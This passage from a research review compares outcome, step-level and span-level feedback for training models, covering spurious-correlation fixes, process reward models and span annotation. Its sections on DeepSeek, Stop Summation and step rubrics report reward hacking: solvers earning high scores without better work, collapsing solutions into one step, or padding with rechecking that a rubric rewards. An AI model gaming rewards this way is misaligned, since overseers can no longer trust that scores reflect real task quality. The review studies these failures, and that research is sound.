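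Judging a saliency map by how convincing it looks is risky. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, whose highlights fit neatly around the fingers. When the researchers hid everything outside the highlights, the classifier's confidence fell by an average of 97 per cent with Grad-CAM++ and 54 per cent with Grad-CAM, which highlighted a broader area. The classifier was using the whole hand, so the Grad-CAM++ maps were less faithful, though an annotator might well have preferred them. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) likewise argues that finding out what a model relies on requires changing the input and observing the effect.

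### Flagging the exceptions

An overseer who already knows the spurious cue can skip the saliency map and flag the cases where the cue is misleading. On Waterbirds, the bird's label and a flag for an unexpected background are enough to sort the images into four groups. Training can then give the rare groups more weight. There are 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 on land, so counting each of the 56 about 19 times would balance the two groups.

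Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that much less retraining can be enough. They first tested a Waterbirds classifier on birds against a plain grey background, which raised its worst-group accuracy from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent. So the classifier had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer was giving too much weight to the background.

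They then retrained only the last layer of the network on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent. The method also raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent in a text classifier for toxic comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women were the spurious cue.

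*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) guesses which examples to flag from the model's own mistakes. It trains a first classifier briefly, flags every training example that classifier gets wrong, and trains a second classifier with those examples repeated many times. The first classifier is stopped early because a fully trained one may memorise the exceptions and leave nothing to flag. On Waterbirds, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent. Group DRO, which focuses training on the worst-performing groups, reached 91.4 per cent but needs a group label for every training example.

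The guessed flags were often wrong. They caught 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land, but the paper's figures imply that about half of all the flagged images were waterbirds on water, where the cue works. These mistaken flags helped, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the data. Removing them lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7 per cent, but replacing every flagged image with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The flags seem to work by changing how much each group counts, so it hardly matters which individual cases they mark.

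Just Train Twice still needs some group labels from people, to choose settings such as how long to train the first classifier. Choosing the settings by average accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.5 per cent, lower than with ordinary training. But 119 labelled images were enough to reach 86.9 per cent. Labelling them would take about ten minutes at a hypothetical five seconds each, which would be very little work for such a large improvement if the overseer already knew what to label.

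The method doesn't always do so well. Lee and colleagues got only 46.9 per cent with it on Waterbirds. Their original classifier was also much worse than Liu and colleagues' (28.4 per cent against 72.6), so the two results aren't directly comparable. On Biased CelebA the method barely helped, because the original classifier had made few mistakes on the training images. More generally, *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another.

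### Later tests of group labels

More recent work supports the idea that group balance is what matters. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the group balance of the data used to train image and text classifiers and to retrain their last layers. Retraining generally helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data.

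Groups are hard to balance when exceptions are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested last-layer retraining on image classifiers. On eight datasets, with only eight examples per group, it raised average group accuracy by at most 8 points, and on one of them accuracy fell slightly. On a ninth, with 93 examples per group, accuracy rose by 10 points. They retrained on images the classifier had already seen, which they say probably weakened the method.

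*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that the shortage gets worse when there are several cues at once. With two classes, one yes/no cue gives four groups, but five give 64, many of which may contain hardly any examples.

Someone also has to supply the group labels. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, a tool that helps people sort images by how similar their saliency maps are. It worked well when the cue was simple, such as a bright background. But when the cue was the strength of a watermark, one of the small groups it found was mostly wrong, with only 20 per cent of its images belonging there.

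The most successful method in their study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, needs no group labels. It divides the work as CRAYON does, but uses edited images instead of saliency maps. A program makes small changes to an image until the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If the classifier's answer goes from "not smiling" to "smiling" only because a watermark got stronger, the teacher rejects the change, and the edited image joins the training data with its original label. Because the answer changed, the teacher knows that the edit affected the classifier, whereas a saliency map doesn't guarantee that the features it highlights did.

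This method had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. On one set of faces with watermarks, it raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3 to 51.2 per cent, compared with 34.1 for last-layer retraining. On one set of tissue images, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. It also needs many judgements, because the program made four edited versions of every image. The teacher in these tests was another classifier, trained on balanced data, so it is not yet known how well people would do the same job.

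## Is it better to mark the first faulty step?

An overseer who flags a written solution as faulty has usually found a faulty step, and a step label records which one. Most research on step labels concerns language models that solve maths problems. In the best-known method, the overseer checks each step in order and stops at the first wrong one.

### How a process reward model works

Much later work builds on the design in OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a language model to write one step per line, then asked people to label the steps in order. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral one is acceptable but makes no progress, and anything else is negative. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution to compare with. They stopped at the first negative step.

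A labeller would mark line 1 of the pens solution (12 × 3 = 32) as negative and stop. They would leave the error in line 2 unlabelled and wouldn't have to decide how to treat line 3.

The reward model is itself a language model. It reads the question and the solution, and at the end of each step it predicts the label a person would give. Training makes the labels that people actually gave more probable. When the trained model reads a new solution, it produces a probability that each step is correct, and Lightman and colleagues multiply these to get one score:

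score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The table applies this to the four attempts at the pens question, using invented probabilities.

| Attempt | Probability that each step is correct | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, reaches 27 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Two slips that cancel, reaches 27 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.0045 | 0.05 |
| First slip only, reaches 24 | 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
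| Takes off 3 pounds, reaches 33 | 0.98, 0.10 | 0.098 | 0.10 |

An outcome label treats the first two attempts as equally good, while the product puts them at opposite ends.

Stopping at the first error also helps justify multiplying the step scores. The reward model is trained only on steps whose predecessors are all acceptable, so p₂ is in effect the probability that step 2 is right given that step 1 is. Multiplying such probabilities gives the chance that the whole solution is right. This partly answers an objection in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), that most process reward models classify each step in isolation and ignore how steps depend on one another. But the reward model isn't trained on steps that follow an error, so its scores for them may mean little.

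Multiplying the step probabilities slightly favours short solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67, while five steps at 0.93 each give 0.70. Scoring by the lowest probability instead would rank the longer solution higher. The choice hardly mattered in Lightman and colleagues' main test, where scoring by the product got 78.2 per cent of problems right and scoring by the minimum got 77.6 per cent.

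### What 800,000 step labels achieved

Lightman and colleagues released their labels as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The problems come from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 was drawn, and a model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. For the main test, that model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 other MATH problems, and the process reward model chose the solution it scored highest for each problem. The chosen solutions had the right final answer 78.2 per cent of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. The process reward model beat both, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

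Lightman and colleagues used the step labels only to train the reward model, and didn't use its scores to train the solver. The 78.2 per cent therefore measures how well step labels teach a model to recognise a right solution among many. It doesn't measure whether they stop a solver from writing faulty steps. The test also checked only final answers, so it doesn't show how many of the chosen solutions had bad working. The labels were poorly suited to finding out, because the researchers mostly gave labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers. Only about 14 per cent of the labelled solutions ended in the right answer, so few labels can have concerned bad working behind a right answer, which is the fault that outcome labels miss.

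The main test wasn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of label, because the outcome reward model learned from a different and much larger set of solutions. So the researchers ran a second experiment with smaller models, in which every reward model learned from the same solutions and only the labels differed:

- whether the final answer was right
- whether the solution contained any faulty step
- which step was the first faulty one

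Human labels would have cost too much at this scale, so the large process reward model supplied both the labels marking the first faulty step and those marking only whether a solution had a fault. Labels on the first faulty step gave the best results at every dataset size. Labels on whether there was a fault came second, and labels on the final answer came last.

This is the clearest evidence that location matters. The middle kind of feedback flags each solution as sound or faulty. For a sound solution, the flag and the step labels both show that every step is right. For a faulty one, the step labels add only the location of the first fault, so that location must account for the difference in results. Lightman and colleagues' explanation is that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking an attempt as wrong gives the reward model very little information. However,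 the small models were learning from another model's judgements, which may be more consistent than people's.

The choice of solutions to label also matters. In another experiment, a small reward model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then filled 80 per cent of the training set with the wrong-answer solutions it rated highest, and the rest with the highest-rated solutions that remained. They estimate that this selection was 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. It also combines the two kinds of feedback sensibly, since outcome labels, which are easy to obtain, identify wrong solutions that the reward model rates highly, and step labels then show where those solutions go wrong.

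The benefit carried over to new exams. On 234 questions from recent American science and maths exams, the process reward model picked correct solutions 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 for the outcome reward model and 61.3 for a majority vote. The gap between the two reward models is about 21 questions. The outcome reward model did worse than the majority vote on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams. It beat the vote only on the AMC exams, which contain competition maths problems like those it was trained on.

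The process reward model could still miss a subtle fault. One problem asked for the chance that two identical bags, each holding five balls of different colours, end up as they began after Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solver counted five ways for this to happen, one per colour, and answered 1/6, and the reward model accepted the count. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the colour he received and can return either.

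Later work with smaller models has found a smaller advantage. In *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward model using three open language models and step labels from DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over three sets of maths problems, the process reward model was ahead by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. With one of the solvers, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.3 to 58.4 per cent as the number of solutions it chose from rose from 128 to 512. They attribute this to step scores assessing only the lines so far, which may all be correct without leading towards the answer. When they also trained the reward model to predict the chance of eventual success, accuracy with 512 solutions rose to 63.4 per cent.

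### Could outcome labels do as well?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that any advantage of step labels probably comes from weak algorithms and not from a lack of information in outcome labels. Suppose we have many solutions of H steps, each with a single total score. We don't know the reward for each step, but we can look for step rewards whose sums best match the totals, and then train on those as if people had supplied them. Theorem 1 limits the error when we use these inferred rewards to predict a new solver's average total score. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most

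H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of scored solutions, |R| is the number of reward functions we are choosing among, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. C measures how well the data cover what the new solver does. (This is a different idea from the coverage of a kind of feedback, so we can call it data coverage.)

To find C, we divide how often the new solver takes each step by how often the scored solutions contain it, and take the largest result. For example, suppose a problem has ten steps, each a choice between two moves. The scored solutions choose at random, and the new solver always makes the better move. If earlier moves don't affect the later situations, C is 2. The same ratio for complete solutions is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and it doubles with every further step. Jia and colleagues prove that a low ratio for single steps is enough for learning from outcomes. The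 conventional view was that the ratio for complete solutions had to be low too, which would make long problems impractical.

This is surprising because errors in the inferred rewards could cancel, with one step rated too high and another too low. The proof relies on different solutions passing through the same situations. Suppose two openings lead to the same position, and two endings are possible from there. If the totals are right for all four combinations, the errors on the two openings must be equal, and so must the errors on the two endings. Equal errors don't change which opening looks better.

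The result is less reassuring for an overseer with a limited budget. To keep the error fixed, n has to grow with H³, so going from 5 steps to 20 multiplies the number of solutions by 64. Theorists call outcome data "no harder up to polynomial factors" because H³ grows much more slowly than an exponential. This is an upper limit, so the true requirement may be lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out a large practical advantage for step labels.

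The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. This causes a problem if we want those rewards to reflect correct working, as the pens question shows. Suppose lines 1, 2 and 3 earn a, b and c respectively when they are correct, and nothing when they are wrong.

- The clean solution reaches the right answer, so a + b + c = 1.
- With two slips, only line 3 is correct and the answer is still right, so c = 1.
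- With the first slip only, lines 2 and 3 are correct and the answer is wrong, so b + c = 0.

So b = −1, and the solver would lose a point for correctly working out a quarter of the bill. The theorem also doesn't allow negative rewards. We could make the step rewards add up by giving the entire reward to the last line whenever the answer is right, but then they would add no information to the outcome label. The guarantee concerns the solver's total score, which is perfect even if the solver reaches its right answers through nonsense.

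*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states a similar condition in terms of information. If knowing which steps are right largely tells you whether the outcome is right, a model rewarded only for predicting outcomes has to learn something about the steps, but it may not if the link is weak. The link is fairly strong in school maths, where Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned to recognise bad steps.

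The argument about cancelling errors also hardly applies to ordinary text. A language model adds each line to everything it has already written, so two different openings never lead to exactly the same position. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a method for learning from preferences, that data coverage for single steps is then essentially the same as for complete solutions. Step labels have the same poor coverage, so the two kinds of label may still be comparable in theory, but the theorem no longer guarantees that either will work with a realistic amount of data.

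Theorem 1 also applies only to solutions collected in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning the solver keeps making new attempts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes in many such problems. They also construct a problem with only two steps in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step feedback as the number of features that determine the reward grows. The problem is artificial, but it shows that parity doesn't always hold.

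### Training the solver on step rewards

Xie and colleagues used step-level feedback to train the solver, which Lightman and colleagues did not do. They first checked 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B to see how often a single score for the whole solution rewards wrong steps or penalises right ones. In solutions with right answers, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong, as mentioned earlier. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9 per cent of the steps were right.

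Of the 388 solutions with right answers, 194 contained at least one wrong step, a trace error of 50 per cent. However, a language model judged the steps, and it can't have been fully reliable, because it found no wrong step in 18 of the solutions with wrong answers. A solution whose steps are all right should normally reach the right answer.

Step-wise Rubric Rewards gives each problem its own rubric, or list of criteria. GPT-5 writes the rubric by comparing right and wrong solutions to the problem and listing the reasoning to include, mistakes to avoid and optional insights. During training, a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, decides which criteria each attempt meets and which step each criterion concerns. The method totals the points for each step, compares that total with the totals for the same-numbered step in other attempts, and adds the result to the usual advantage from the outcome label.

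Suppose step 1 of the pens question is worth 0.4 points, given only for finding the full price of 36 pounds. The four attempts score 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.4 on that step, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Attempt | Step 1 | From the outcome | From the step | Total push on step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, reaches 27 | 12 × 3 = 36 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Two slips, reaches 27 | 12 × 3 = 32 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
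| First slip only, reaches 24 | 12 × 3 = 32 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Takes off 3 pounds, reaches 33 | 12 × 3 = 36 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With outcome labels alone, the right line and the wrong line are each rewarded once and penalized once, so the model learns nothing about 12 × 3 from these attempts. With step rewards, the right line receives a total of +2 and the wrong line −2.

The table shows average accuracy over six sets of maths problems, in per cent. DAPO is a later outcome-only method than GRPO.

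| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Outcome labels, GRPO | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| Outcome labels, DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric, one score for the whole solution | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric, a score for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The last two rows use the same rubrics and judge, so the difference between them is the closest estimate of how much locating the error helps: 3.6 points for the smaller solver and 2.8 for the larger. Problems that took more steps tended to benefit more. But switching from GRPO to DAPO gained 9 to 11 points without any extra feedback. That supports Jia and colleagues' suspicion that better algorithms can recover much of what outcome labels seem to lack.

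Xie and colleagues also report that the share of AIME 2025 problems solved with a right answer and fully correct steps rose from 34.5 to 46.7 per cent when the rubric scores went to individual steps. These figures come from one attempt at each of 30 problems, or 10 of 29 solutions (one had no readable steps) against 14 of 30, so the difference could easily be chance. Final answers on the same problems improved less, from 43.2 to 49.1 per cent, but that result is more reliable because it rests on 32 attempts at each problem.

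The share of attempts in which the solver kept rewriting or rechecking the same steps fell from 48.1 to 26.5 per cent. According to the paper, a single rubric score rewards visible effort such as rechecking, so the solver learns to produce more of it.

No training labels came from people. Two of the researchers checked 664 of the judge's decisions and agreed with it on 89 per cent of the criteria. When both tied a criterion to a particular step, they chose the same step 81 per cent of the time. So nearly a fifth of these rewards probably went to the wrong step, but accuracy still improved. A much smaller judge, Qwen3-4B, also beat the single rubric score, by 2 points instead of 3.6.

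### After the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error for a practical reason. Without an answer key, a labeler has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking that step should take about as long as marking the whole solution right or wrong. But if a model makes two unrelated mistakes, the second goes unmarked until the model stops making the first.

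Xie and colleagues had the judge check every step on the assumption that the earlier ones were correct. A judge following this rule would accept line 3 of the pens solution, 32 − 5 = 27. The rule gives a solver credit for sound technique after a slip, but the 49.9 per cent therefore includes steps that are valid only if an earlier wrong number is treated as right. Some of these steps would be useless in a correct solution.

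The first wrong line may not be where the error began, either. A solver can choose a bad plan in line 1 and write nothing false until line 4. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) is about this gap between an error's origin and its appearance.

Solvers that correct themselves are a more serious problem for the rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an intermediate version of a model that got several lines into an equation, wrote "Wait", and started checking its work from the beginning. If such a model abandons a wrong line and then solves the problem correctly, a labeller who stops at the first error never sees the correction. A low probability on the abandoned line would also keep the product of the step probabilities low, however good the rest was. Lightman and colleagues' solver wrote tidy solutions, and Xie and colleagues turned off extended thinking, so neither study shows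 how well step labels work on long reasoning with false starts.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. It trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with simple rules that checked the answer and the format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, so a solver can improve greatly without step labels. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for abandoning process reward models, but no measurements of the ones DeepSeek tried. It also says that DeepSeek's failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

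The first reason is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Maths solutions divide fairly naturally into lines, but Tayal and colleagues note that step labels are difficult to define wherever intermediate correctness is ambiguous. Overseers don't have to label every line, and *The Critical Horizon* (2026) treats a label every k steps as a compromise between step and outcome labels. Solvers can also change the size of a step during training, and once a solution has only one step, a step label is no more informative than a flag. Xie and colleagues found that without the comparison between same-numbered steps, their solver began to put everything into a single step, and average accuracy fell to 56.8 per cent. *Logs of PURE*, a set of training records from another project, describes a solver that did the same because its reward calculation favoured answers with fewer steps.

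DeepSeek's second reason is that steps are hard to judge, since people can't label enough of them and models may label them badly. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a solver can benefit from quite inaccurate step labels, at least when training also relies on outcome labels.

The third reason is reward hacking, in which a solver learns to get high scores without doing the task better. DeepSeek considers this inevitable with a learned process reward model, and retraining the reward model takes substantial resources. But this objection applies to learned reward models in general, and DeepSeek avoided outcome reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason. It also accepts that process reward models are good at choosing among finished solutions, which is how Lightman and colleagues used theirs.

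*Stop Summation* (2025) replies that much of the hacking comes from adding up the step rewards. Suppose one solution has nine steps that score 0.9 each and one faulty step that scores 0.1, while another has five good steps that score 0.95 each. The sums are 8.2 and 4.75, so the faulty solution scores higher. Judging each solution by its worst step gives 0.1 and 0.95, so the sound one scores higher. In the paper's experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum step reward worked.

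Using the minimum did not entirely prevent reward hacking. In a write-up of the same project, Cheng, Li and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 per cent over five maths benchmarks with step rewards alone, measured before hacking set in, and 48.3 per cent with outcome labels alone. Combining step rewards on every problem with outcome labels on a tenth of them raised the average to 53.3 per cent and kept training stable for 500 rounds. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is far smaller than R1, so the result doesn't settle whether the same mixture would work at the scale where DeepSeek gave up.

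## Does marking passages in long answers help?

Reports and explanations don't divide into steps as neatly as maths solutions do, and they are rarely entirely right or wrong. An answer about the American Revolution might give the correct date for France's entry into the war, misstate a treaty and then include irrelevant material. An overseer can mark the faulty passages in the output, which is called span annotation.

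### One score for a mixed answer

People find it hard to choose between two long answers when each has different faults. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four people compared the same 100 pairs of answers and agreed only moderately (Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.47).

A single score is also hard for a model to learn from. Suppose the score for an answer is the sum of what its paragraphs deserve. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, show that reinforcement learning then pushes paragraph t up or down in proportion to

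r_t + R_−t

where r_t is what that paragraph deserves and R_−t is the total for all the others. If an answer has six paragraphs whose quality varies independently and by the same amount, only a sixth of the variation in the score comes from any one of them. A good paragraph in a poor answer gets pushed down, like a correct step in a failed maths solution, so the model needs more attempts to learn which paragraphs were good.

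Xu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B to write research reports, with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring them. Training with a single score for each report led to 33.4 out of 100 on a benchmark of such reports. Scoring each paragraph and adding up the scores led to 34.2, and applying each paragraph's score only to that paragraph led to 35.6. So about a third of the gain came from judging the report in parts, and the rest from applying each score only to its own paragraph. People who ranked reports from three models also preferred those from the model trained this way, which had an average rank of 1.84, against 2.41 for the model trained with a single score and 2.72 for Qwen3-8B without this training.

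Smaller units weren't always better. In another test, the benchmark score rose from 34.3 with two segments to 37.0 with six, then fell to 33.6 with ten. Xu and colleagues suggest that very fine divisions make the whole document less coherent.

*SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in models that write about images. Local scores helped consistently when the segments were unrelated, such as descriptions of separate photographs. Results were mixed for short, direct answers to questions about charts. An equal mix of local scores and a score for the whole answer worked best for captions to the parts of one scientific figure, which share context.

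### Three kinds of error, three units

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study. Its first experiment used no new human marks. GPT-2, an early language model, continued prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and a classifier trained on millions of human judgements scored the toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before that sentence was added minus its score afterwards.

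Suppose the toxicity starts at 0 and is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after the first, second and third sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, so the second sentence gets the largest penalty. They add up to −0.5, while the single reward for the whole text is +0.5. This sum and the single reward always differ by the same constant, so both methods rank finished texts the same way, but only the sentence rewards show where the toxicity arose.

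The most toxic of four continuations for each test prompt had an average toxicity of 0.081 with sentence rewards and 0.130 with the single reward, compared with 0.192 before training. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of where rewards are given. However, the researchers tuned the two versions separately, and the one with sentence rewards ended up with a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. They found that a weaker penalty tends to lower toxicity, so it may explain some of the gap.

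In the second experiment, a small language model, T5-large, answered questions using Wikipedia passages provided with each question. Human annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind.

| Error | Unit that gets a score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 0.3 |
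| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

The reward for the token at position t combines all three:

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j [t = T_jk] × w_k × R_k(j) − β × log(P ÷ P₀)

T_jk is the position where segment j ends for reward model k, R_k(j) is that model's score for the segment, and w_k is its weight. The square bracket equals 1 if the token ends the segment and 0 otherwise. The last term is the penalty for drift, where P and P₀ are the token's probabilities under the current and original models. Each reward model therefore adds its weighted score whenever one of its segments ends, and the penalty slightly lowers the reward for any token that training has made more likely.

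The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence, that water takes longer to boil there, is relevant but false, so it gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second, that water boils at a lower temperature there, is relevant and true, so it gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The completeness score adds 0.3 at the end.

Wu and colleagues compared this method with training on outcome labels, in which people chose the better of two answers. On 200 test questions, people found fewer errors of fact and relevance in answers from the model trained with detailed rewards. They judged its answer more complete in 19.5 per cent of cases and less complete in 9.5 per cent. Their overall preference for its answers was weaker, at 30.5 per cent against 24.5, with the rest tied. This difference, 61 answers against 49, could easily be chance.

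These results are weaker evidence than the toxicity test that marking passages helps. The detailed feedback also separated the kinds of error, which may have helped by itself, and the completeness score isn't tied to any passage. The completeness reward model picked the right answer in 70.9 per cent of its test pairs, while the one trained on overall preferences scored 57.2 per cent with more than twice as many training pairs. Wu and colleagues conclude that people judge a specific fault more reliably than overall quality. But a program derived the completeness pairs from people's corrected answers, so those labels may just have been more consistent.

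### When the rewards compete

Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time. The relevance and facts columns show the share of segments that the reward models classified as error-free. The completeness score has no fixed scale.

| Reward removed | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
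| Facts | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

The model copied long stretches of the passages when trained without the relevance reward, and gave short answers with made-up details when trained without the facts reward. Even with all three rewards, the relevance score rose for the first 250 training steps and then fell, while the completeness score fell and then rose.

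Marking irrelevant passages accurately can make answers worse in other ways. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, average length fell from 110 to 75, and the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 0.860 to 0.760. Span annotations show where each fault is, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of fault matters, which a person choosing between two whole answers does implicitly.

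### Rewriting the disliked passages

CH-Wang and colleagues used the marks to produce better answers rather than scores. Their annotators read Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to demanding questions about a document, such as a news article or a restaurant review. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, such as "too wordy" or "factually wrong". This took little longer than choosing between two answers. On average, they disliked 4.7 passages per answer.

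The same language model then rewrote its answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right. With three disliked passages, this gives four versions, A₀ to A₃. The researchers could train on each adjacent pair (A₀ and A₁, A₁ and A₂, A₂ and A₃), on the first edit alone (A₀ and A₁), or on the full rewrite (A₀ and A₃). In each case, training teaches the model to prefer the later version.

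Adjacent versions of an answer show where the fault was without a separate label. A common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. The words before the edit are identical, so their probabilities cancel out and only the edit and the text after it affect the result. But DPO sometimes broke the model completely when the versions were this similar, so the researchers used a variant designed for such pairs.

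The trained models were compared using Elo ratings, which come from chess. A 169-point lead means winning about 73 per cent of comparisons, and a 22-point lead about 53 per cent.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| First edit only | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
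| Full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Stepwise edits, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The human ratings are imprecise because they come from 263 comparisons over 40 prompts. Stepwise edits scored higher than ordinary ranked pairs, with a 95 per cent interval of 4 to 247 points for the difference. The interval for their lead over full rewrites was −52 to 155 points, so the intermediate steps brought no statistically significant gain.

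Full rewrites alone account for 147 of the 169 points between ordinary pairs and stepwise edits. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the model learning from a better version of its own answer, rather than from being shown which passage was wrong. The pattern was similar in Song and colleagues' logic puzzles, where the model gained a great deal from learning to produce its revised answers on the first try.

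The marks may still have helped produce good rewrites. But the experiment can't show how much they contributed, because the researchers never had the model rewrite its answers without human feedback, or with the reasons but not the locations.

Spreading the edits across the answer may matter too. With the same number of pairs, the GPT-4 judge rated the model trained on a sample from all the steps 167 points above the one trained on first edits alone. In both cases, each pair differed by a single edit, but the sample included corrections to later passages. CH-Wang and colleagues think marking just one passage per answer might work well, which would save time. If so, overseers should probably not always mark the first fault they see.

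### Do people mark the same passages?

The exact boundaries of marked passages are a poor test of whether two annotators agree. Suppose a translation from German says "lazy fox" where the original says "lazy dog". If one annotator marks "fox" and another "lazy fox", their boundaries differ, but they have found the same error.

*LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) points out that Cohen's kappa doesn't suit free highlighting because it needs a fixed set of units to compare. Researchers often use an F1 score instead, which combines the share of the first person's marks that match the second's with the share of the second's that match the first's. If one person marks "fox" and the other marks "lazy fox", all of the first person's characters match but only 3 of the second's 8 do, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or about 0.55.

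Agreement is low even by this more forgiving measure. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared people's marks on machine translations. F1 was 0.51 when one shared character counted as a match, and 0.43 when the score depended on how many characters overlapped. For minor errors it was 0.33. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports agreement of 0.28 to 0.34 for overlapping marks on summaries, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the type of error also had to match.

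Wu and colleagues also found low agreement on the exact boundaries of errors when two people annotated the same 300 answers. But the annotators agreed for 83 per cent of sub-sentences on whether there was a relevance error, for 92 per cent of sentences on whether there was a factual error, and for 85 per cent of answers on whether information was missing. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If errors were as common as in the rest of the data, the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) would be roughly 0.66 for relevance and 0.60 for missing information, which is fairly good. Because annotators agreed more on whether a passage contained an error than on its exact boundaries, Wu and colleagues discarded the boundaries and turned each mark into a yes or no for the sentence or sub-sentence containing it.

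In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators showed negligible agreement on which exact passages to mark and why. The researchers argue that this isn't real disagreement, because nobody asked the annotators to mark every fault, and one person might well accept another's marks. That is plausible, but the study didn't ask annotators to review each other's work. With so little overlap, the corrections a model learns from depend heavily on who read the answer.

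### Checking each step against a source

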